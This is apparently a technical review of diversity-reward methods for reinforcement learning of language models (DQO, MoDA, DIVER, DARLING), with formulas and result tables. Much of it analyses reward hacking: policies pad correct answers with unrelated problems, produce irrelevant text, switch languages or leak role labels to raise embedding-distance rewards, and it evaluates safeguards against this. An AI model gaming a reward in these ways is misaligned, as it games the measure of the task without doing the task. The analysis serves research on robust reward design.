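Although the two solutions are identical, the distance is 0.5 when the endings count as much as the solution (w = 1) and 0.9 when they count three times as much.

Independent token vectors partly cancel out, so the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, and tripling the tokens in an ending doesn't triple its weight. Endings as long as the solution still give a distance of 0.5, but endings three times as long give 0.75, and endings must be nine times as long to reach 0.9. If the token vectors in each passage all point the same way, endings three times as long do give 0.9, and real text lies between these two cases.

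The embeddings of unrelated texts aren't always at right angles. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.111 under all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.520 under bge-base-en-v1.5. If the solution and the endings all have similarity c to one another, the distance becomes w²(1 − c) / (1 + w² + 2wc).

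| Similarity of unrelated texts | Distance, w = 1 | Distance, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.111 (as with mpnet) | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 0.520 (as with bge) | 0.16 | 0.33 |

DQO's embedder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is probably close to the second row, because it placed the unrelated sentences about the weather and the stadium 0.85 to 0.90 apart.

Extra length alone doesn't increase the distance between responses. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to various lengths and compared them with each other. Increasing the length from 10 words to 150 raised the average similarity under bge from 0.452 to 0.612, while under mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. A policy therefore gains distance only if its endings differ from those of the other responses. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) finds that when a text moves between topics, pooling makes its embedding harder to distinguish from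 others, so an ending on one unrelated subject may earn a higher reward than one that covers several.

The position of the unrelated text also matters, and text at the end tends to count for less than simple averaging implies. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted placeholder Latin into documents and compared the new embeddings with the originals. When the insertion was 20% as long as the document, the average similarity with bge-m3 and e5-large-v2 was 0.963 for insertions at the end and 0.885 for insertions at the start. If different insertions push the embedding in unrelated directions, two copies of a document with different endings of this size would be about 0.07 apart, and two with different openings about 0.22 apart. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar bias in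 OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one dataset, the embedding of a whole text had a similarity of 0.87 to the embedding of its beginning and 0.73 to the embedding of its end.

Even a modest embedding distance can have a large effect on training, because GRPO magnifies small reward differences when correctness scores are tied. If four responses give the same correct solution and only one adds an unrelated ending, that response gets a DQO reward of 0.49 with w = 1, while the others get 0.26 each. Its advantage is then +1.73.

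The embedder's input limit determines how much of the added text can affect the distance. Chen and colleagues capped GSM8K responses at 256 tokens, which is also their embedder's default limit, so nearly all the added text could count. The match is only approximate because the two models tokenize text differently. If a solution fills the input limit, text after it has no effect. The policy could still raise its reward by shortening the solution or by putting the unrelated text first, where it would probably move the embedding more. Embedders with longer limits leave more room for unrelated text at the end.

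### Multiplying diversity by similarity to the prompt

Chen and colleagues tried to fix the reward by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response. They reasoned that a response would then get a large diversity reward only if it was close in meaning to the prompt.

The policy got around this by adding irrelevant text after a correct answer. In one problem, Bobby takes a 30-minute lunch and two 15-minute breaks each day, and the question asks for the total hours over five days. The response correctly answers 5. It then introduces Bobby's dog, which needs a two-minute walk for every meal, and calculates that seven meals require 14 minutes of walking.

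The new problem keeps Bobby, the minutes and the style of a school word problem, so the response stays fairly close to the prompt. But the dog and its meals make the response different from those with other endings, so it also gets a diversity reward.

A simplified calculation shows why the multiplication doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the solution has the same embedding as the prompt, a related ending has a similarity of 0.6 to both, and the endings otherwise point in different directions. The table gives the reward per response when all four responses in a group have the same kind of ending.

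| Ending | Similarity to prompt | DQO reward | DQO reward × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Unrelated, w = 1 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Unrelated, w = 3 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Related, w = 1 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Related, w = 3 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The multiplication cancels the gain from long unrelated endings. Related endings of either length still get a higher reward than no ending, and so do shorter unrelated ones, because a response that stops after the solution has the lowest diversity, even though it has the highest similarity to the prompt.

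### A reward model that reads the whole response

Chen and colleagues report that the padding did not occur when the quality score came from a Skywork reward model with about a billion parameters, which scores the entire response. An unrequested second problem presumably lowers that score, whereas it does not affect the answer checker's result.

This protection works only if the weights are set so that padding lowers the quality term more than it raises the diversity term. Chen and colleagues divided the quality scores by an empirical maximum. In groups of four, the diversity reward has a range of 0.47, which grows to 2.35 at a diversity weight of 5, the largest they tried on GSM8K. Accuracy held up at that weight, but it doesn't measure padding after a correct answer.

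Needing a reward model is also a drawback on tasks that otherwise have only an answer checker. A checker applies a fixed rule and needs almost no computation, while a reward model estimates quality and can score a fluent wrong solution above a clumsy correct one. On hard problems, a small reward model may be unable to evaluate the reasoning. Chen and colleagues list the dependence on a reward model as a limitation, because developers commonly train reasoning systems on answer checks alone. A designer could use the checker for correctness and the reward model only to penalise irrelevant text, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that combination.

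### Embedding only part of the response

Chen and colleagues tried only two remedies for padding, the prompt-similarity factor and the reward model. Several other systems have features that might prevent it, but their designers did not test them for this purpose.

The simplest fix is to leave the added text out of the embedding. Embedding only the final number would be useless in mathematics, because all correct responses would have the same embedding. In EVOL-RL, Zhou and colleagues embed the reasoning extracted from each response. If the extraction stops at the first marked answer, text added after it earns no novelty reward, but unrelated text before the answer would still affect the reward.

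EVOL-RL also uses the last marked answer in a response as its final answer, so the response about Bobby would have the answer 14 and be wrong. The response with the unrelated question about powers of 5 would still count as correct, as long as it ended before marking a second answer.

Zhou and colleagues checked embedding similarity against a language model's judgments and grouped the results by response length, which provides indirect evidence about padding. Among the longest responses, the judge labeled 95.6% of the least similar pairs as using different approaches, compared with 83.3% among the shortest. If padding were responsible for most of the large distances, many of the least similar pairs would share an approach, so padding probably wasn't the main source of distance in these long responses.

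*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) embeds only the model's final answer, leaving out its hidden thinking trace. The policy therefore can't gain distance by rambling in the trace, but irrelevant sentences in the answer still affect the embedding.

### Capping the bonus

DIVER (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*) rewards variety in wording or equations, which it measures without embeddings. It has several safeguards against reward hacking. Its textual measure is one minus a response's average BLEU overlap with the others in its group. Its equation measure is the share of a response's formulas that appear in none of the others.

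Padding can raise both novelty scores. If a solution contains four formulas that the other responses also use, its equation score is 0. Adding four formulas from an unrelated problem raises the score to 0.5, and adding twelve instead raises it to 0.75.

Hu and colleagues cap the diversity score at 0.65, multiply it by a weight of 0.1 that shrinks during training, and add it only to correct responses. The bonus is at most 0.065, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. This stops diversity from outweighing correctness, but a correct response padded with irrelevant text still qualifies for the bonus. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO can magnify a small difference in the bonus. The cap removes the incentive to pad only once a response's diversity score reaches 0.65. The trained model's textual diversity averaged 0.70, so many of its responses may have reached the cap.

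DIVER also proves that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, which would mean that a policy gains nothing by padding its answers. The proof treats the bonus as a series of small rewards, each for the change in diversity when the policy adds a token. For a response of finite length, the guarantee holds only if the diversity value returns to zero at the end. In DIVER it doesn't, because the total bonus depends on the finished response's diversity, so a more unusual correct response gets a larger reward than an ordinary one.

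The experiments provide better evidence than the proof. When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, responses became far longer and test accuracy fell sharply. Giving it only to correct responses avoided both problems. This doesn't show that a cap prevents padding, because Hu and colleagues didn't check whether the correct responses contained irrelevant text, and they used other safeguards besides the cap.

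### Limiting length

A maximum length doesn't prevent padding by itself. The 256-token cap in Chen and colleagues' GSM8K setup still left room for irrelevant text after a short solution. A tighter cap would leave less room but would also cut off solutions to harder problems.

Hu and colleagues tested a length penalty while giving the diversity bonus to all responses. The penalty stopped responses from getting longer, but accuracy stayed poor. They didn't combine the penalty with a bonus for correct answers only, which would be closer to the GSM8K case.

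Measuring diversity only over the start of a response would also exclude most endings. Hu and colleagues tried measuring only the first 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens of responses that were typically 1,600 tokens or longer. Accuracy was best when they measured the whole response, so excluding the endings might reduce accuracy.

### Counting strategies instead of distance

*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) rewards rare solution strategies instead of measuring distance between whole texts. Its policy writes code to solve optimisation problems and declares its type of solution strategy. Correct responses earn a larger bonus when their strategy is rare in the group, and a smaller bonus rewards rare ways of running the same strategy. Adding an unrelated paragraph doesn't change the strategy, so it shouldn't increase the main bonus. Because the policy could declare a rare strategy and use a common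 one, simple rules check the declaration against the content of the response before it counts. This method requires a set of strategies that rules can recognise, which is easier to define for optimisation code than for stories or open-ended mathematics.

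## Distance rewards with and without a quality threshold

On open-ended questions, a quality gate has to use a reward model's scores instead of an answer checker. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses such a gate in its method, MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment). The paper also includes versions trained without the gate, which show what a policy does when it can increase distance no matter how much quality drops.

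### Six roles and a threshold for each prompt

MoDA trains one policy to answer each prompt six times, with a different line in the system prompt each time ("You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on). The lines don't describe the roles, so the policy has to learn how to make the answers differ. After training, users can include the role lines to get several different answers, or leave them out to get a single ordinary one.

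Response i gets the reward

rᵢ = qᵢ + 100 gᵢ dᵢ + penalties

Here qᵢ is a quality reward and gᵢ is the gate, which is 1 if the response is good enough and 0 otherwise. The distance dᵢ is half the cosine distance to the closest of the other five responses:

dᵢ = min (1 − cos(φᵢ, φⱼ)) / 2, over all j other than i

The embeddings come from all-MiniLM-L6-v2. The penalties apply to excessive length, answers in the wrong language, and formatting faults, including role labels that leak into the answer.

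To set the gate, the developers had the original model answer each prompt five times and scored the answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. The threshold for that prompt is

τ = lowest score + α (highest score − mean score)

Suppose the five answers score 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10, with a mean of 6. If α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, so a response can pass with a lower score than four of the five original answers. If α is 1, the threshold is 6. The developers don't give their value of α, so it is unclear how strict the threshold was.

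The quality reward uses the same threshold. For a response with score s,

q = μ tanh((s − τ)/σ)

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so q always lies between −μ and μ. The scale σ is proportional to the gap between the mean and lowest scores of the original answers. When those answers all have nearly the same score, σ is small and q jumps almost directly from −μ to μ at the threshold.

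Once a response passes the quality threshold, distance affects the reward far more than further quality does. A cosine distance of 1 adds 50 points, because the formula halves it and multiplies it by 100. The training settings include a "thresholding base reward" of 0.5, which is probably μ. If so, the full range of the quality reward is worth only as much as a cosine distance of 0.02, and the policy gains little reward by exceeding the threshold.

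When novelty is measured by average distance, a response that fails the gate can still raise the rewards of others. In the rainy-afternoon example, the two book suggestions earned novelty for their distance from the bread answer, which had failed the gate. MoDA's nearest-neighbour rule avoids this problem, because adding a response can't increase the distance to the nearest one.

### Removing the gate

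The developers compared several rewards on Qwen3-8B with thinking disabled, so the model answered without hidden reasoning. The training set had 8,000 ordinary instructions and 2,000 open-ended prompts from the Infinite-Chat dataset, and each version trained on it twice. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks covering math, knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. The last two columns describe ten answers to each of 100 new Infinite-Chat prompts, with the role lines included. The Vendi score there can't exceed 10.

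| Training | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 | 1.90 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 | 1.82 |
| Distance only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 | 9.77 |
| Quality + 1 × distance | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 | 2.33 |
| Quality + 10 × distance | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 | 9.64 |
| Quality + 100 × distance | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 | 8.75 |
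| MoDA (gated, weight 100) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 | 2.69 |

Without the gate, a large weight on distance left the policy with an average accuracy of 5–11% whenever the prompt contained a role line. Four of the seven benchmarks are yes/no or four-option tests, and guessing on those four alone would give an overall average of about 18%. Most responses therefore contained no usable answer.

The ten answers rotated through the six roles, so four roles were used twice. The Vendi score of 9.77 out of 10 means that even answers from the same role were almost unrelated, so the policy had not settled on one strange text per role.

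The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same weight. Accuracy with roles is 5.4% without the gate and 71.6% with it. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose five responses in a group are sensible, each with a quality reward of 0.4 and a cosine distance of 0.10 to its nearest neighbour. The sixth is irrelevant, with a quality reward of −0.5 and a distance of 0.90. The table assumes that the ungated versions use the same bounded quality reward, and gives the GRPO advantage in brackets.

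| Reward | Each sensible response | Irrelevant response |
|---|---|---|
| Quality + 1 × distance | 0.45 (+0.45) | −0.05 (−2.24) |
| Quality + 10 × distance | 0.90 (−0.45) | 4.00 (+2.24) |
| Quality + 100 × distance | 5.40 (−0.45) | 44.50 (+2.24) |
| Gated, weight 100 | 5.40 (+0.45) | −0.50 (−2.24) |

The irrelevant response scores higher once the weight exceeds 2.25, because the quality reward can fall only to −0.5 while the distance term keeps growing with the weight. Weights of 10 and 100 then give identical advantages, which is consistent with the nearly identical accuracies in the experiment. A sensible answer can still score well if it is the only one in its group. But two sensible answers to the same question usually have similar embeddings, so both score below irrelevant text.

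The developers conclude that the gate makes the choice of weight less critical. This is plausible, but they tested the gated reward at only one weight. They also didn't test the ungated reward at any weight between 1 and 10, so a carefully chosen weight in that range might bring it closer to MoDA.

The numbered roles contributed less than the quality threshold. When all six responses had the same line, "You are Role 1.", the policy still reached a distance of 0.239 with 69.9% accuracy. Six hand-written personas, such as "a skeptical analyst", gave a distance of only 0.194.

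### Why irrelevant texts are about 1 apart

The cosine distance between two texts can be as high as 2, but the mean pairwise distance among k texts is at most 1 + 1/(k − 1). This limit is 1.11 for ten texts and almost exactly 1, the distance between vectors at a right angle, for thousands. It holds for any embedder, even if the texts are unrelated.

Some embedders come close to that limit. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared nineteen embedders and found that contrastive training usually spreads a model's vectors over many directions, while plain language models tend to pack them into a few. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In the 384 dimensions of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, their cosine similarity is typically within about 0.05 of zero.

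Measurements on real text give similar values. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, embedded answers by 43 language models to prompts from the dataset that MoDA's developers used. To find pairs with different ideas, they clustered the embeddings and, separately, grouped the answers by main idea, as labeled by a language model. The table's distance for Reddit comments comes from Liu and Shu.

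| Pair of texts | Embedder | Typical distance |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas in answer to one prompt | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.28–0.30 |
| Unrelated Reddit comments | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.89 |
| Answers to different prompts | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.89 |

Policies trained without a quality threshold reached distances of 0.97 to 0.99 between answers to the same question, which is farther apart than ordinary answers to different questions. Answers to the same question share a subject, vocabulary and format, which keeps their embeddings close. A policy can approach a distance of 1 only by dropping most of the features that make a text an answer to the prompt.

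These comparisons across embedders are rough. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six embedders' scores for the same sentence pairs with human ratings. Pairs that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 or all-mpnet-base-v2 gave a cosine similarity near 0.8 had human ratings of 0.70 to 0.76 out of 1, while pairs that e5-base or gte-base scored near 0.8 had ratings of only about 0.2.

### Language mixing, verbosity and leaked labels

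A policy can also gain distance while still answering the question, for example by switching or mixing languages, since all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is an English model. Models in its family performed poorly on other languages in *MMTEB* (2025), a multilingual benchmark.

The MoDA paper reports this problem. Quality fell in some cases when models were trained without the language penalty, and the problem was severe with GLM-4-9B. The penalty's weight was 0.1 for Qwen3-8B. If a response in the wrong language loses that amount once, a gain of 0.002 in cosine distance offsets the loss. Unless Qwen3-8B rarely switched languages, the gate must have discouraged switching more than the penalty did.

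For GLM-4-9B, the developers give the increased weight as 100 in one place and 10 in another. A penalty of 100 cancels the largest possible distance reward, but a penalty of 10 cancels only a cosine distance of 0.2, so a response at a right angle to the others would still gain reward by switching languages if it passed the gate.

Verbosity can add distance because each answer can surround the same content with different explanations. MoDA penalises only answers longer than 512 tokens, which is twice the embedder's default limit. A long, unusual introduction can therefore add distance without a penalty if the whole answer stays under 512 tokens.

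Leaking role labels is a simpler way to raise the distance reward. If one response begins "As role 3" and another "As role 5", the embeddings differ slightly even when the answers are the same. In one version, the developers told the policy to start its responses with "APPLE", "ORANGE" and other fruit names, and they dealt with a similar problem by removing those words before computing any distance. They list no weight for the formatting penalty. No experiment removed the three penalties one at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

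GLM-4-9B also learned to open with needless phrases such as "As a model...". The developers attribute this to the reward model, which tends to score wordy answers higher even when a short one is better. Adding the same phrase to every answer doesn't raise the distance reward, since shared text brings embeddings closer together. But it did raise the quality score, so the quality gate couldn't prevent it.

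Removing the phrases raised GLM-4-9B's quality score on NoveltyBench, a set of creative prompts, from 2.74 to 3.30. The untrained model had scored 4.14, so the phrases explain less than half of the decline. Chen and colleagues found that a reward model stopped a policy trained with DQO from padding correct answers, but the GLM-4-9B result shows that a reward model can also encourage useless text.

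### Results with the gate in place

For the main results, the developers trained Qwen3-8B for four passes instead of two. They report distance and the score of a discriminator, a small network trained to predict whether two answers differ in meaning. The table shows each measure before and after training, with and without thinking. HypoBench asks for scientific hypotheses, and PreScience asks for the title and abstract of a plausible follow-up to earlier papers.

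| Task | Thinking | Distance | Discriminator | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat | No | 0.132 → 0.482 | 0.400 → 0.472 | not measured |
| NoveltyBench | No | 0.224 → 0.470 | 0.493 → 0.537 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| HypoBench | No | 0.144 → 0.547 | 0.384 → 0.480 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| PreScience | No | 0.155 → 0.176 | 0.431 → 0.440 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| Infinite-Chat | Yes | 0.136 → 0.909 | 0.400 → 0.600 | not measured |
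| NoveltyBench | Yes | 0.258 → 0.800 | 0.510 → 0.589 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench | Yes | 0.164 → 0.875 | 0.399 → 0.579 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience | Yes | 0.136 → 0.194 | 0.441 → 0.439 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports as its main result a 265% rise in distance on Infinite-Chat without thinking. The best earlier method in the comparison, DivPO, reached 0.274, and DARLING, which uses a trained classifier instead of distance, reached 0.203. An earlier conference abstract for the paper gave the improvement as only 29.1%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the version and training set-up.

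Quality rose along with distance in only one of the six rows that measure quality. In that row, NoveltyBench without thinking, distance doubled and quality rose by almost a fifth. However, a larger Skywork reward model scores the answers there, so it may reward some of the same features as the model used in training. The quality losses on HypoBench were small. PreScience compares each proposal with the one paper that followed, which puts varied proposals at a disadvantage, and the test covers only ten research contexts.

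With thinking, MoDA's results look more like those of the ungated policies. Its distance on Infinite-Chat was 0.909, about what Schaeffer and colleagues found between answers to different prompts. On NoveltyBench, quality fell by 31%, even though the benchmark's score is meant to reward several distinct good answers. The developers don't report this model's accuracy with the role lines, so the table doesn't show how many of its answers were still relevant.

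The developers report "quality" for Infinite-Chat as average accuracy on the seven other benchmarks, without the role lines. It rose from 62.9% to 73.2% without thinking and from 75.8% to 76.8% with thinking. These figures measure the policy's ordinary behaviour, not the quality of the open-ended answers whose distance is reported beside them. The policy trained only on distance still scored 61.1%, less than two points below the original model, although it could hardly answer anything when a role line was present.

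Judged by the accuracy of single answers, MoDA preserved the model's abilities. Without thinking, average accuracy rose by 10.3 points, and two benchmarks account for 8.7 of those points. Accuracy rose from 48.4% to 73.4% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and from 22.2% to 57.9% on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose slightly without thinking but fell from 90.3% to 83.9% with it.

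The best evidence that the gate keeps varied answers accurate comes from the two-pass experiment, where the trained policy reached 71.6% accuracy with roles, compared with 56.6% for the untrained model with the same role lines. But that policy's distance was only 0.257. The reported accuracy without roles is 73.2% for both the two-pass and four-pass versions, which may be a coincidence or a figure copied from one run to the other.

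### Scoring the policy with a similar embedder

On Infinite-Chat without thinking, MoDA raised distance by 265% and the discriminator's score by 18%. These percentages aren't comparable, because the discriminator's scores span a narrower range. The original model scored 0.400 on the discriminator, and the policy trained only on distance scored 0.656, the highest in the ablations. MoDA covered 28% of the gap between these two models in discriminator score and 41% in distance. The discriminator's scores therefore support a real change, but a smaller one than distance suggests.

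Distance sometimes rose while the discriminator score fell or stayed the same. On NoveltyBench, GLM-4-9B's distance rose from 0.408 to 0.521 after training, while its discriminator score fell from 0.544 to 0.502. For Llama-3.1-8B, average distance over the four tasks rose from 0.312 to 0.390, while the average discriminator score stayed at 0.464.

The discriminator also depends on embeddings. Its main inputs are the all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings of the two answers, and it learned to predict entailment labels from them. To produce these labels, a separate language model checked whether each answer implied the other and labelled the pair as the same only if both did. Under this rule, two irrelevant answers count as different, as do two answers that make the same suggestion if one adds a detail the other lacks. It is therefore unsurprising that the discriminator gave its highest score to a policy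 that had stopped answering questions.

The developers refer readers to an appendix for the embedder used to measure the reported distances, but the appendix doesn't name one for that measure. It was probably all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which was used to compute the reward. A distance of 0.993 at least rules out an embedder like e5, whose similarities cluster near the top of the scale. If the same embedder was used for both the reward and the measurement, the reported distances are weak evidence of real variety.

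Measures of a different kind from the reward are a better check. In the SEPO experiments, Chen and colleagues also ran one model under many system prompts, and they compared diversity scores from embeddings, n-grams and a language-model judge. Across methods, the scores correlated only moderately (0.55 to 0.67). Lee and colleagues found, with solution methods, that a judge is also a poor check if it supplied the reward.

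Schaeffer and colleagues asked fifteen models for metaphors and reworded the request to encourage originality, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the reworded requests, the embeddings spread over many more directions, but the effective number of ideas, according to a language model's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The share of responses that the labelling model couldn't assign to any idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%.

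### Counting the answers

For some prompts, different answers can be counted without an embedder. Over 100 requests for a shade of blue with thinking disabled, MoDA's policy named 40 different shades, the original model named 18, and a prompting method that uses random strings as a source of variety named 16. This is the strongest evidence that the added distance includes new content, although asking for a name is a favourable case because many short answers are equally good.

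The longer examples are mixed. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples when asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, so the variety may partly come from associations between titles.

The developers also asked for a random chess move in reply to White's opening move, b3. The original model always moved the same pawn. MoDA's roles produced three different legal replies for Black, but one role gave a move for White, and two roles gave nearly identical responses.

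When asked for a cocktail made with rum, the original model gave six answers, and three were margaritas, which are normally made with tequila. All six of MoDA's recipes contained rum. One was a mojito and most of the others had unfamiliar names, such as "The Midnight Mallard" and "Phantom of the Caribbean", though several combined rum, pineapple and lime in similar proportions. The texts around the recipes differed much more. One told the story of a ghost ship, and another welcomed the reader to a library in a place called Oasis Prime. The reward increases when this kind of framing differs, as well as when the drink does.

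## A trained same-meaning classifier in place of distance

Part of the reward for MoDA's rum recipes came from the stories around them, because a sentence embedding reflects everything in a response. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced distance with a yes-or-no judgment of whether two responses are equivalent. Its method, DARLING (diversity-aware reinforcement learning), gets this judgment from a classifier trained on human labels.

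### Which answers count as the same

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) originally used the classifier in *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark that counts how many different answers a model gives to prompts such as "Tell me a riddle." They treat two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Otherwise, the answers are "functionally equivalent", as are two stories with the same plot but different character names.

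The team labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers in this way, then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model, on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The classifier agreed with the human label on 79% of the test pairs. An appendix gives 71%, but Li and colleagues also report 79% for the same classifier. With so few test pairs, the true rate could be from about 70% to 86%. One team member was responsible for the labels, so they may largely reflect one person's sense of what counts as different.

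Zhang and colleagues found that the classifier matched the labels better than BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. They don't mention testing the cosine distance of sentence embeddings, so their result doesn't show that the classifier beats an embedder. Embeddings reached 90% accuracy in Tevet and Berant's content test, but that test was easier.

The original classifier could process only 512 tokens. Li and colleagues trained a new one from ModernBERT-base, which accepts 8,192 tokens, on the same labelled pairs. It agreed with the human labels 78% of the time, more often than GPT-4o or o1-mini did. That figure covers texts of all lengths, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles long ones. The classifier also takes only the two responses as input, without the prompt, even though the prompt can determine whether a second answer is useful.

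### Turning the judgments into a reward

Li and colleagues illustrate the reward with four responses to the prompt "Write a short joke about programming." Two play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two differ from them and from each other. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that the classifier labels as different in meaning from it. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three responses, so its diversity is 2/3. The other two jokes each have a diversity of 3/3. DARLING multiplies this diversity value by the reward model's quality score.

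This share equals the average distance when each distance is either 0 (equivalent) or 1 (different). *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of rewards that multiply quality by average pairwise distance, where the distance can be a yes-or-no classifier.

The rainy-afternoon example shows what changes. The table assumes that the classifier correctly recognises the two book suggestions as equivalent.

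| Response | Quality | Average distance | Share that differ | Quality × distance | Quality × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (novel) | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| B (good book) | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| C (bread) | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Suppose the policy rewords B so that its distance from A rises from 0.04 to 0.33, the same distance as between the two remarks about sunny weather. If B's distance from C stays the same, its reward rises from 0.27 to 0.37 under the distance rule but stays at 0.35 under the classifier. A and B, the two book suggestions, still get credit for differing from C, the bread answer, but rewording B doesn't increase its reward as long as the classifier correctly judges that A and B mean the same thing.

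Scoring each pair as 0 or 1 also removes the clustering flaw that led Chen and colleagues to use a determinant. Two pairs of duplicates now average 0.67 and four different answers average 1, wherever their embeddings lie. However, each further idea still adds less to the average than the one before, as it does with embedding distance.

The main drawback is that the classifier does not measure how different two responses are. If all eight responses in a group are equivalent, each has a diversity of 0, so multiplying quality by diversity makes every reward 0 and the group provides no training signal, even about quality. If all eight count as different, each has a diversity of 1 and only quality affects the reward, so replacing eight mildly different stories with eight very different ones does not increase the diversity score.

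Multiplying quality by diversity can also reverse the incentive to be diverse. Albalak and colleagues describe DARLING's quality score as unbounded, so it can be negative. If a response scores −2, a higher diversity multiplier lowers its reward, and the policy would get a higher reward by repeating itself.

### Results on open-ended prompts

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, sampling eight responses per prompt. They also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify noise in the reward model's scores, and tested this change separately in their ablations. The table shows the number of distinct answers among ten samples, counted with NoveltyBench's original classifier. AlpacaEval is the length-adjusted share of comparisons that a model wins against GPT-4-turbo, with GPT-4o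 as the judge.

| Reward | Divided by standard deviation? | Distinct answers | Distinct 4-grams | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| Quality only (ordinary GRPO) | Yes | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| Quality only | No | 2.28 | 94.1% | 52.6% |
| Quality × 4-gram novelty | Yes | 2.79 | 93.9% | 48.5% |
| Quality × 4-gram novelty | No | 3.59 | 95.6% | 53.8% |
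| Quality × classifier | Yes | 3.35 | 94.9% | 51.6% |
| Quality × classifier (DARLING) | No | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

A measure of wording would have missed almost all of the collapse in answer diversity. Ordinary GRPO cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, but the share of distinct 4-grams fell by only about one percentage point. Without the division, only 2.28 of ten answers were distinct, yet the 4-gram share ended slightly above the original model's.

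DARLING kept the number of distinct answers close to the original model's. It produced 5.49, while the fairest baseline, GRPO without the division, produced 2.28, so the classifier reward greatly increased diversity. The classifier reward explains less of the improvement in quality. Removing the division alone accounts for 3.8 of the 6.4 points by which DARLING beats ordinary GRPO on AlpacaEval. On the Arena-Hard benchmark's creative-writing prompts, removing the division raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%, and adding the classifier raised it only to 68.8%. On Arena-Hard's difficult mathematics and coding prompts, DARLING scored 31.1% and ordinary GRPO 33.9%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

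The classifier that counts distinct answers and the one that supplies the reward are different networks, but they were trained on the same 1,000 labelled pairs and probably make some of the same errors. EQ-Bench, a creative-writing test scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is a more independent check. DARLING was rated 905 on it, compared with 659 for ordinary GRPO, and its greatest strengths were originality and avoiding clichés.

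Adding the diversity score to quality, after putting both on the same scale, worked nearly as well as multiplying them. It gave 5.23 distinct answers and an AlpacaEval score of 53.2%.

With Llama-3.3-70B, the number of distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31 under ordinary GRPO and rose to 4.26 under DARLING. AlpacaEval scores were 73.3% for GRPO and 80.4% for DARLING. DARLING made this model more varied than it was before training, whereas it mostly kept the smaller model from losing variety.

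### A separate classifier for mathematics

The NoveltyBench labels cover open-ended requests, so Li and colleagues needed new labels for mathematics. They collected solutions from eight models and used Llama-3.3-70B to label whether pairs of solutions used different strategies. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-4B to predict these labels. Its predictions matched Llama's labels on 89% of 200 held-out pairs, but this figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

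Under the labelling instructions, two solutions also count as different if they share a general approach but differ in important intermediate steps. A policy can therefore raise its diversity without finding a new method.

The table shows average scores on four sets of competition problems, with an answer checker supplying the quality score.

| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
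| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, 4-gram novelty | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, GRPO | 32.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, DARLING | 36.1 | 70.2 |

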